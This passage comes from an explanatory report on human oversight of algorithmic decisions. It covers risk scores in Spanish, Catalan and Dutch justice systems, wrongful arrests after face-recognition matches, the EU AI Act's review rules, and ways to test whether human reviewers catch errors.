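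Selective labels affect these numbers too. Of the 196 women the system classified as at risk, 179 made no new report. Some of them may have been safe because the police protected them, and these cases look the same in the data as false alarms. Others may have suffered violence and not reported it.

The consequences of a false alarm also depend on who uses the risk level. When the police act on one, they visit or watch over a woman who turns out to be safe, which barely restricts the accused man's rights. Martínez Garay warns that a false alarm would be much harder to justify if a judge automatically used the same level to restrict his freedom. The study found no sign that judges generally do this now, but predicts that they will use the levels more in future.

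Victims may have little opportunity to correct a risk level that is too low. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the victims it interviewed rarely knew an algorithm had been used in their cases. The newspaper's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that Spain's government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness. Figures on how often officers overrode the old version are therefore a poor guide to what officers do now.

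### RisCanvi: scores in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as whether a prisoner will reoffend violently. It scores inmates on 43 factors, including education, history of violence and addiction, and affected about 7,713 people in 2022, according to Euronews (2024). Staff use the results in decisions about parole and how strict a prisoner's regime should be.

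AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that professionals "seem" to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases. This is the article's impression rather than a count of case files, and the Wisconsin trial shows how often people can agree with an algorithm without being influenced by it. Martínez Cristóbal goes further and argues from legal sources, technical assessments and official documents that automation bias and a defensive culture in the Spanish civil service lead professionals to disregard their own judgement. That fits Albright's account of judges seeking protection from blame. But these sources are better evidence of the pressures on staff than of how often staff give in to them.

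Martínez Garay found that the RisCanvi tool was fairly good at identifying prisoners with a low risk of violent reoffending but much weaker at identifying those with a high risk. Many of the prisoners it rated high-risk did not reoffend. It would therefore be reasonable to use a low score to grant more freedom and to treat a high score with caution. Prosecutors, however, tended to give great weight to medium and high scores when judges reviewed prisoners' classifications, so the tool's least reliable results may be used against prisoners where they do the most harm.

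An experiment suggests that the tool can help its users. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked participants, including members of the public, students, data scientists and professionals who worked with the real system, to predict whether people released from prison would return for a new crime. The study used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. An earlier version of the study reports that algorithmic support systematically made predictions more accurate.

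Because everyone in the experiment's cases had left prison, the researchers could check every prediction. Parole staff can't check predictions about the prisoners they keep inside. But participants in an experiment don't have to answer for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, so the result is better evidence of what people can do with the tool than of what staff will do.

Staff often have no current score to follow or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) describes a study of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or the last one was more than six months old.

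### OxRec: a coding error that staff did not catch

The Dutch probation service is the clearest example of reviewers working with a faulty tool. Its staff advise prosecutors, judges and prisons, and since 2018 have used a tool called OxRec to estimate whether someone will reoffend within two years. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the software had contained three faults from the start.

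The most serious fault was that programmers had swapped two formulas, so OxRec applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. This made prisoners look less likely to reoffend and everyone else more likely. The software also gave too little weight to drug problems, using 0.512 where the published model has 0.571. The third fault, misclassifying people who had spent less than six months in prison, had no further effect because the swapped formulas cancelled it out.

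The model also had problems. OxRec's developers had trained it on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch service lowered everyone's scores after a validation but never retrained the model, and it defined 11 of the 13 variables differently from the developers. Staff could not record a severe mental illness, so the tool scored everyone as if they had none. OxRec's AUC was 0.68 on Dutch data, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than one who does not, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

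The inspectorate simulated the effect of these faults. For general reoffending, about 21% of results fell into the wrong risk category (low, medium or high). Two-thirds of those were too low, and the rest, nearly 7% of all results, were too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% were in the wrong category. The simulation covered every possible combination of answers, so the error rate among real people may differ. Staff used OxRec roughly 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. At the simulated error rate, they would have received about 9,000 wrong categories for general reoffending each year.

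Staff could disagree with OxRec, and their final assessment matched its result in 78% of cases. Although they departed from it in the other 22%, the faults went unnoticed for about seven years. Someone who reads one file at a time sees one surprising score. Only comparing many scores, or checking the code against the published formula, would reveal that two formulas had been swapped. A second look at each case is therefore a poor safeguard against this kind of error, however conscientious the reviewer.

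The working arrangements weakened it further. Staff saw a percentage and a category but not the factors behind them. The software asked for the final assessment immediately after showing the result, which encourages people to stay close to the number they have just seen. Staff had to give reasons for departing from the tool's result. A training podcast told them that their own judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that if they thought the risk was medium and the tool rated it low, they could check whether the score was only a point or two from medium and adjust their judgement accordingly.

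Five staff members whom the inspectorate interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could be decisive in doubtful cases, but some stressed that they still had to justify their conclusions and could depart from the tool. The 78% agreement rate doesn't show how much staff relied on OxRec, because they knew the criminal record that the tool used and would often have reached the same category independently. Staff agreed with the result in 82.1% of cases for a group of tools used in sexual offence cases, in which the inspectorate found no coding faults, so agreement was almost as high for the faulty OxRec software.

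It is unclear how many risk-scoring tools the EU AI Act's oversight duties will cover. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate rejected this and considers OxRec a high-risk system, with most duties applying from August 2030. But it does not count the sexual offence tools as AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Martínez Garay reads the Act more narrowly and would exclude VioGén and RisCanvi in their present form. The inspectorate's reading is better on learning, since the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. Simple scoring tools may still escape the duties, although they can influence a decision just as much as AI systems can. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to examine the boundary between ordinary statistics and AI.

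The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Dutch justice ministry explained the pause to parliament in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Staff would continue to assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague might check their work. The service planned to bring OxRec back after repairing it.

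The ministry had no remedy for people it had already assessed. It said that nobody could establish afterwards whether the wrong scores had changed the advice, let alone the sentences, because the advice rested on a human judgement that could not be reconstructed. If staff had recorded their own assessment before seeing the score, as Green and Sterz et al. recommend for other systems, the service could at least have found the cases in which they changed their minds.

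## Checking a face-recognition match before an arrest

A reviewer who checks a face match has one advantage over someone who reviews a risk score, because whether two photos show the same person has a right answer. But people often get it wrong, and the software makes their job harder by picking out the faces that look most like the suspect's.

### From a video still to an arrest

*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*, decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division in 2023, shows how a face-recognition search can lead to an arrest. In November 2019, a security camera recorded a man robbing a shop in West New York, New Jersey. Detectives sent a still from the footage to a state intelligence centre as a *probe image*, the picture that police submit for a search. An investigator there found no match and offered to try again with a better picture.

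Detectives sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a new still and ran it through the department's databases. The software returned lists of candidates with confidence scores, and the detective offered one of them, Francisco Arteaga, as a "possible match".

The New Jersey detectives put Arteaga's photo among five photos of other people and showed them to two shop employees in separate interviews. Both picked Arteaga. One was the manager, who had not been there during the robbery but thought she had met the robber earlier. She had watched the footage two or three times. Arteaga denied involvement, but prosecutors charged him.

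Each step has a different overseer, and the suspect usually learns least about the early ones.

| Step | Who oversees it | What the suspect usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | The officer or analyst who selects and edits it | Nothing at the time |
| Candidate list | The analyst, within limits set by the software | Nothing, unless the defence obtains the list |
| Analyst's choice | Sometimes a second analyst or a supervisor | Perhaps that the police had a "lead" |
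| Corroboration | The detective | Any witness identification that prosecutors rely on |
| Arrest | A judge, if the police request a warrant | The accusation |

The judge is the only overseer from outside the police, but depends on what the detective writes in the warrant application.

### Why a false match looks right

Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching the probe to any other person, and the database holds a million people, none of whom is the robber. The expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one per search. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

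Suppose that face-recognition software makes one false match per million comparisons and searches a database of one million photos. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database in half of all searches and the software always finds them. A hundred searches would produce 50 true matches and about 100 false ones, so only a third of the matches would be right. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the search that led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, Robert Williams, covered 49 million photos. At the same error rate of one per million, a search of that size would produce about 49 false matches.

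Police often don't apply such a strict threshold in their searches. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the New Jersey Supreme Court that police may set the threshold low so that the software always returns a full list. A list of ten different people contains at least nine who are not the culprit. In the Williams case, the list had 243 images, and the examiner chose the ninth.

A false match is one of the closest lookalikes in the database, and a larger database will usually contain a closer one. The reviewer has to tell this lookalike apart from the culprit, often using a blurred still.

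### How well people check candidate faces

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested this task with Australian passport photos. Software searched more than a million images and returned eight candidates for each target. The correct person was on the list half the time. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a candidate or say that the target was absent.

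Untrained people, mostly students, were right 47.6% of the time when they checked lists of possible matches. Passport staff who checked such lists as part of their daily work did no better, at 48.1%. Someone who always answered that the person was absent from the list would have scored 50%. Seven specialist facial examiners reached 69.1%, mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. Years of employment made no difference, but individual passport officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%, so testing staff before assigning them this work could help more than relying on experience.

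The photos in that study were often taken many years apart, and the software is now old. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, used four current commercial algorithms and high-quality photos. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, one pair at a time, with no time limit. Most pairs showed two different people whom an algorithm would match at some setting.

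Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only a lenient setting would let through, and 21% of those that would pass a strict setting. They accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others, although the algorithms were similarly accurate. They recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person.

Edakoth and colleagues rightly warn that strict settings make human review less effective, but strict settings still protect more people. If a lenient threshold produced 1,000 false matches per million comparisons, roughly 85 would remain after review, compared with about two if a stricter threshold produced ten. But the false matches that pass a strict threshold are the ones a reviewer is least likely to catch. In the one-in-a-million example, if reviewers accepted a fifth of the false matches, they would approve a wrong person about once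 every five searches. That rate would probably be higher with blurred footage and lower with trained examiners.

### Whether the system's ranking sways the reviewer

Unlike the volunteers in that experiment, police analysts usually know the algorithm's decision, and they may also see a score and the candidate's criminal record.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people recruited online to compare a perpetrator's photo with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the perpetrator, averaging 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. But the scores did not affect whom they identified, as each candidate received about a third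 of the identifications.

Background information affected that choice more. In a second task, participants most often misidentified the candidate whom the researchers had randomly described as having committed similar crimes. An analyst who sees a criminal record may therefore find the match more convincing, and a detective may then treat the match and the record as separate pieces of evidence.

The most worrying result is that 74% of participants picked a candidate in the first task, even though none was known to be the perpetrator and the researchers presumed all were innocent. Participants had no training and faced no consequences for a mistake, so this is not an estimate of police error. But it suggests that people given a short list tend to assume the right answer is on it.

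Other research did find that the system's output changed decisions. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top of a randomly ordered list. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that an algorithm's decision swayed reviewers more when masks hid part of the face, though they were no less confident. Poor images may therefore make people rely more on the software without realising it. Police could hide the scores, shuffle the list and withhold criminal records until the analyst has chosen, all at very little cost.

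### Why an eyewitness is not independent confirmation

Detectives often try to confirm a match by showing the matched person's photo to a witness. The software selected that person because they look like the culprit, and the witness is judging the same resemblance, so both can pick out the same innocent lookalike. The witness's identification would be strong evidence if the suspect had come to the detectives' attention for some other reason, such as a fingerprint.

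Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 participants recruited at a US university. Participants studied photos of a "suspect", took a short break and then viewed six faces one at a time. In some lineups, the researchers replaced the suspect with the closest lookalike that software found in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five faces were less similar and stayed the same.

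Participants picked the lookalike 8% of the time when it came from the smallest database, 9% when it came from the middle one and 20% when it came from the largest. With the largest database, they picked the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler, so the lineup was biased against that innocent person.

The experiment used only six lookalikes from the largest database, all of them Black men, so one or two unusually close resemblances could have affected the result. The paper also concludes that a larger database makes witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for that is weaker because confidence was not significantly higher with the largest database than with the smallest. The main finding still fits the arithmetic, and police databases can be a thousand times larger than the largest one tested.

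### Wrongful arrests and the checks police skipped

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in the US in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because people who never learn about a face-recognition search can't connect it to their arrest. Argueta and colleagues list nine cases, including Robert Williams's and Porcha Woodruff's, in which a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup.

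Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime. The victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy, which should have made detectives doubt the match. They also used an old driving licence photo in the lineup, although a newer one existed. The victim picked Woodruff, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Williams alleged in his lawsuit that the detective misled the judge by leaving information out of the warrant application. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, says on its page *Williams v. City of Detroit* that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

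Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and he spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case once he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He alleges in a lawsuit that the detective relied on a face match alone, although the department's policy treated a match only as a lead. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from many claims for damages.

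The ruling does not mean Osorio has won. It may also do little to help people like Woodruff, because police can argue that a witness corroborated the match. The useful check in both cases was to look for facts that didn't depend on the face, such as where the suspect was that day.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 deals directly with the lineup problem. The city paid him $300,000, according to Ed White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also agreed to new rules, which the local broadcaster WXYZ summarises:

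- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup based on a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

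Examiners must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable, such as a poor probe image, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they used face recognition as evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after the Williams arrest it had already introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. Woodruff was still arrested in 2023, so the extra sign-offs were evidently not enough. Three people who compare the same two photos can all make the same mistake. The settlement's requirement for other evidence is a better safeguard, and Indiana passed a similar rule into law in 2026.

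### Two people under the AI Act, and the police exception

The EU's main safeguard is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which bars a deployer from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator, and suggests that automatic logs could be sufficient proof of the two checks.

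If each reviewer wrongly accepted 21% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, only about 4% of false matches would get past both. But a close lookalike is likely to fool both, so the benefit of a second reviewer would be smaller. It would shrink further if the second reviewer knew what the first had decided, which is why the word "separately" is important.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police can't waive it themselves, because the exception has to come from the law. But the European Commission's text of the article sets no test for what is disproportionate, so a country could remove the second check for the users who can arrest people.

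Article 26 would still bar police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a retrospective face search. As in Kentucky, how much this protects people depends largely on whether an eyewitness's identification of the same lookalike counts as additional evidence. Neither AI Act rule applies until December 2027.

The AI Act does not cover UK police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Bridges* case that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the watchlist. The force pointed out that a person reviewed every match, but the court replied that people also make mistakes, particularly in identification. It also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

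### What the defence can find out

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name, error rates and source code, every edited version of the probe image, the candidate list and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors handed over the matched photo and the top ten candidates for each still, with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the witnesses had identified Arteaga and the software had only supplied a photo. The appeal court reversed that decision in June 2023 because the defence needed the information to test whether the search was reliable.

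Arteaga gained little from the ruling. Prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the New York police had run the search, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail, and he pleaded guilty so he could return to his family. Public defenders told the newspaper that prosecutors were still not providing the information in other cases.

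The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the right in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a murder case decided on 24 June 2026. Police had run face-recognition searches on an Instagram photo of a man whom an informant knew as "Fat Daddy". One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten. In another, the top five results were all photos of him. Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial.

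The court disagreed and ruled that prosecutors must identify the software, its version, its known error rates, the database and the operator. They must also disclose how police used the software, including the original and edited probe images and the photos that matched. The court expects defendants to need this basic information in most cases, but it rejected an automatic right to all 13 items. If prosecutors have good cause to protect the source code, a defendant must show a particular need for it before getting access.

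This order of priority seems sensible. Source code would rarely show why an analyst picked one face from a list, but the list might show that seven other people looked more like the man in the photo. Miles could use that to argue that police had the wrong person, or to question how carefully they investigated. The court let the trial judge decide what should happen if prosecutors again fail to produce the records.

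## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Researchers can score people who check face matches because they know which photos show the same person. An employer or police force rarely knows how often its own reviewers are right. Someone has to test those reviewers to find out, because published experiments can't show whether a particular team catches errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on AI oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little connection to what overseers do at work.

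### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a deployer meets the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

In the first, an auditor turns the article into a checklist and checks, for example, whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, has had training, and has a stop button. This is cheap and resembles the audits companies already undergo. It can prove that the deployer took a step, such as running a course, but not that the step had any effect. The list also has no clear end, because an auditor can always add another skill the reviewer should have or another limit on working hours.

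The second way is an empirical test in which reviewers monitor the system for a set period and researchers record whether the reviewers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This produces direct evidence, but it takes staff who can design and interpret experiments, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test, for example after a software update or when new reviewers join. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without a compliance department will struggle most with this uncertainty. They also warn that without concrete standards, a deployer can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

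They suggest combining the two, using an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. But a clear pass on the checklist can also mislead, since a recruiter who follows every score could satisfy all three items above. A deployer that wants to check its own reviewers needs much less than a research programme. Reviewing 200 prepared cases at five minutes each takes about 17 hours of staff time, a small expense for an employer that screens thousands of people.

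Checklists are still useful for gathering documents. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements for providers into guiding questions about recruitment software, and they leave empirical evaluation to later work. EU institutions can use the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) to assess themselves, though the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance. It includes some measurements, such as the error detection rate and how often reviewers override the system.

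### Access to data, time and authority

An inspector can start by going through a case with a reviewer to see what appears on the screen, as the Dutch data protection authority recommends in its draft *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The authority also suggests asking whether the reviewer can see the data the algorithm used, correct them and request more. The reviewer also needs the original documents, because a recruiter who sees only the fields extracted from a CV can't notice what the software misread.

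A deployer can make reviewers' access look better than it is by putting documents behind several menus that nobody opens. It can also show reviewers too much, since few people can make sense of hundreds of data points. Logs of which documents reviewers open are better evidence than a list of what they could open.

Time per case is easy to measure, and a very short time can show that a case wasn't reviewed properly, but a long time doesn't prove that it was. A reviewer who closes a 12-page file after five seconds has not read it, while one who keeps it open for ten minutes may have read it or may have left their desk. Requiring at least two minutes per case would raise the recorded times, but reviewers could meet the requirement by waiting before they click. An average also hides the difference between a reviewer who spends a minute on every case and one who skims most cases and studies the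 difficult ones. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, which is harder to fake than a minimum viewing time.

Formal authority to change a decision is weak evidence that reviewers catch errors, because managers can undermine that authority. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and employment advisers had the authority to change the category. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices produced by Robodebt, an automated welfare debt system, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many processed notices without proper review.

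An inspector should ask for the reviewers' targets and find out what happened to the last few people who overrode the system. Confidential interviews would help, though reviewers who fear their managers may still not speak freely. The final Dutch guidance, published in July 2025, calls for reviewers to have manageable workloads and real authority to override the system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

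### What an override rate can show

Suppose a system processes 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Each answer is yes or no, so overriding a right answer makes it wrong. The table compares four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Overrides | System errors caught | Right outputs overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
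| Overrides only glaring errors | 5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first two reviewers both override 5% of decisions. The one who overrides at random would, on average, catch 5% of the 50 errors, or 2.5, and reverse about 47.5 correct decisions, leaving nearly twice as many wrong decisions as the system would have made alone. An inspector who knows only that the override rate matches the system's 5% error rate can't tell whether the reviewer is correcting every error or making the results worse.

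An inspector who knows roughly how many errors the system makes can still use the override rate to set limits on how well the reviewer performed. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 10 has caught at most 20% of the errors, and one who overrides 150 has overturned at least 100 correct outputs. A high override rate may also reflect the software more than the reviewer. The EDPS checklist treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign that the system is deficient and should not go into production.

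Override rates are easy to manipulate once someone sets a target. A recruiter who must override 5% of recommendations can meet the target by rejecting a few borderline candidates whom nobody was going to hire. In Colorado, employers also have a reason to want some overrides, because decisions that depart from the system's output can help them show that a human decided.

### Checking whether the overrides were right

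The next step is to have an independent expert re-examine the overridden cases. This distinguishes the first two reviewers, because all of the first one's overrides were right and only about 5% of the second one's were. But the third reviewer, who caught only five glaring errors, also scores 100%. A deployer that reports only the accuracy of overrides rewards reviewers for overriding only when they are certain.

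The expert therefore has to re-examine some of the accepted outputs too. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and calls for samples that contain different kinds of outcomes, such as acceptances and rejections. For the reviewer who overrode at random, a 10% sample of the 950 accepted outputs would contain about five errors, enough to reveal a problem. Finding no errors in a sample doesn't rule out errors in the rest. If 28 errors remained among the 950, a random sample of 95 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

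A sample can also mislead if the expert sees the reviewer's decision first, since they may go along with it, or if the deployer chooses the cases, since it can leave out those that might make it look bad. The EDPS also points out that sampling happens after the decisions have taken effect. People outside the sample don't benefit unless the deployer then looks for similar cases.

### Seeded-error tests

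Real errors are often too rare to test reviewers on. At an error rate of 5%, an expert would have to re-examine about 800 cases to find 40 errors. A seeded-error test avoids this problem by placing known wrong outputs among correct ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as a model for other kinds of oversight. The software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether they found or missed the item. Not knowing when the next one will appear also keeps screeners alert during long periods when nothing is wrong.

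Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 40 seeded errors, a detection rate of 60%. With so few errors, luck could have raised or lowered the result. The Wilson score interval, a standard formula for this problem, gives the range of detection rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 40, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. If someone repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the reviewer's true detection rate for errors like these.

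An inspector could reject a deployer's claim that this reviewer catches 80% or 90% of such errors. The inspector could not conclude that the reviewer catches more than half, because a true rate of 45% is also compatible with the result. If the reviewer had caught 96 errors out of 160, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 52% to 67%, and the inspector could then conclude that the reviewer catches more than half. The AI Act sets no minimum rate, so the test cannot settle whether 60% is good enough.

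A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects every output catches all 40 errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI-generated assessments of teaching videos, reports both. Experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs, so they could clearly tell the two apart. If a reviewer with those rates checked the 1,000 cases above and overrode every output they objected to, they would correct 22 errors and overturn 95 right answers, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 123. When errors are rare, even a fairly low false-alarm rate can introduce more errors than review corrects.

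That calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally, which is often wrong. An employer that interviews an unsuitable applicant loses an hour, whereas an applicant who is wrongly rejected may lose a job. If reviewers only add people to the interview list, 22 corrections may justify 95 false alarms. The deployer should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it sees the results.

The experts in the study changed their ratings in 21% of instances after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct output. Flagging an error and reaching the right final decision are therefore separate skills, and a test should record both.

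An organisation can most easily pass a seeded-error test by planting obvious errors. A recruiter who notices that a CV belongs to a different person may still miss a subtle scoring error. The test's confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for a poor choice of errors. Managers can also warn reviewers that a test is coming, or reuse cases until everyone recognises them. An inspector can prevent much of this by choosing the errors, basing them on mistakes the system has actually made, and keeping the test dates secret.

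### Planting errors in live cases

A baggage screener who misses a fictional weapon harms nobody, because there is no weapon in the bag, but a false risk score planted in a real defendant's file to test reviewers could keep that person in jail if they miss it. The EDPS checklist supports planting anomalies regularly only where the test affects no individuals and does not impair the reviewers' performance.

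In hiring, a deployer could meet that condition by adding fictional applicants to the shortlist without removing any real ones. If the recruiter normally sees 100 applicants, the test version could show 105, and someone outside the hiring team could remove the five fictional ones before any invitations go out. The deployer should allow for the recruiter having slightly less time for each real applicant.

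Judges are harder to test because a court can't invent a defendant for a live hearing, and nobody should deceive a judge about a real one. The safer method is to add errors to the files of closed cases and have judges review them in a training session. The judges would know they were being tested and would probably pay more attention than usual, so the results would show how well they catch errors under good conditions. If they miss most of the errors even then, there is little reason to expect them to do better in court.

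To treat reviewers fairly, a deployer can tell them that it plants errors, without saying when, and use the results to improve the review screen or the workload before it considers disciplining anyone. Reviewers who expect punishment for each missed error have a reason to object to every automated decision.

### Randomly withholding the recommendation

A seeded-error test does not show how much the system influences ordinary decisions. To measure that, a deployer can hide the recommendation in a random selection of cases, as in the Dane County trial, and compare how often reviewers reach the same result as the system when the recommendation is hidden and when it is shown.

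Suppose a reviewer agrees with the system in 140 of 200 cases (70%) when its recommendation is hidden, and in 180 of 200 (90%) when it is visible. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 28. An inspector can conclude that seeing the recommendations changed a substantial share of decisions, though the reviewer would have agreed with most of them anyway.

The difference does not show whether the influence was good, since moving towards the system improves decisions if the system is more accurate than the reviewer. A difference of zero can also mislead, because the recommendation might move the reviewer towards the system in some cases and away from it in others. To measure automation bias directly, a deployer can use prepared cases with known answers and show a wrong recommendation to half the reviewers and none to the rest. If 85% of those without a recommendation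 answer correctly and only 60% of those with the wrong one do, the wrong recommendation has lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of reviewers without the system, and *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* suggests having them make several decisions before they see the algorithm's output. These tests are much stronger if the cases are selected at random. If managers hide the output only in easy cases, reviewers will often agree with the system and appear independent. The test also fails if reviewers can look up the hidden output or get more time for the cases where it is hidden.

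If a system chooses which cases reviewers see, hiding its scores does not remove its influence. A recruiter who sees the top 100 applicants without their scores is still choosing from the software's list. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on their competence.

The Dutch draft's remedy is to mix in random people whom the algorithm did not select. An employer could add 20 of the other 900 applicants to each list without marking them. Over 50 similar vacancies, recruiters would assess 1,000 such people. If they wanted to interview almost as large a share of them as of the top-ranked applicants, the ranking would be adding little by the recruiters' own standards. The test could also get some wrongly rejected applicants an interview.

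### When there is no agreed right answer

Most of these methods require someone to know the right decision, but in hiring and bail people often don't agree on what it is. Two careful judges can disagree about releasing the same defendant because they weigh liberty and risk differently, and no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Langer and colleagues add that a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an output may be an error under one definition and correct under another.

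The Dutch draft gives an example from recruitment. After an interview, an assessor thinks that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on the style of the cover letter. The assessor begins to doubt their own judgement because the number seems more precise. A seeded-error test cannot determine whether the assessor or the algorithm is right.

A deployer can still test the parts of the decision that have right answers. For example, it is an error for a defendant's file to include another person's conviction, whatever one believes about how bail should be decided. It is also an error for hiring software to miss a qualification listed in an application. The deployer can also give reviewers two files that differ only in the applicant's name, several weeks apart. If the reviewers follow a recommendation to interview one applicant and reject the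 other, at least one of the decisions is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

For the rest, the deployer can have two reviewers decide independently and record how often they agree. The EDPS checklist also includes this measure. If experienced recruiters agree on only 80% of applicants, it makes no sense to mark a colleague wrong for differing from one of them on the other 20%. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since reviewers may share a prejudice. The EDPS also advises giving reviewers criteria for a good decision when the task has no clear right answer. An inspector can then check whether reviewers followed the criteria, though this shows only whether their decisions were consistent with the policy.

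Reports of test results should reflect these limits. An inspector can check the claim that "reviewers caught 60% of planted factual errors", but not the claim that "oversight is 60% effective", because the second claim also covers judgements that nobody tested.

### Dividing oversight between people

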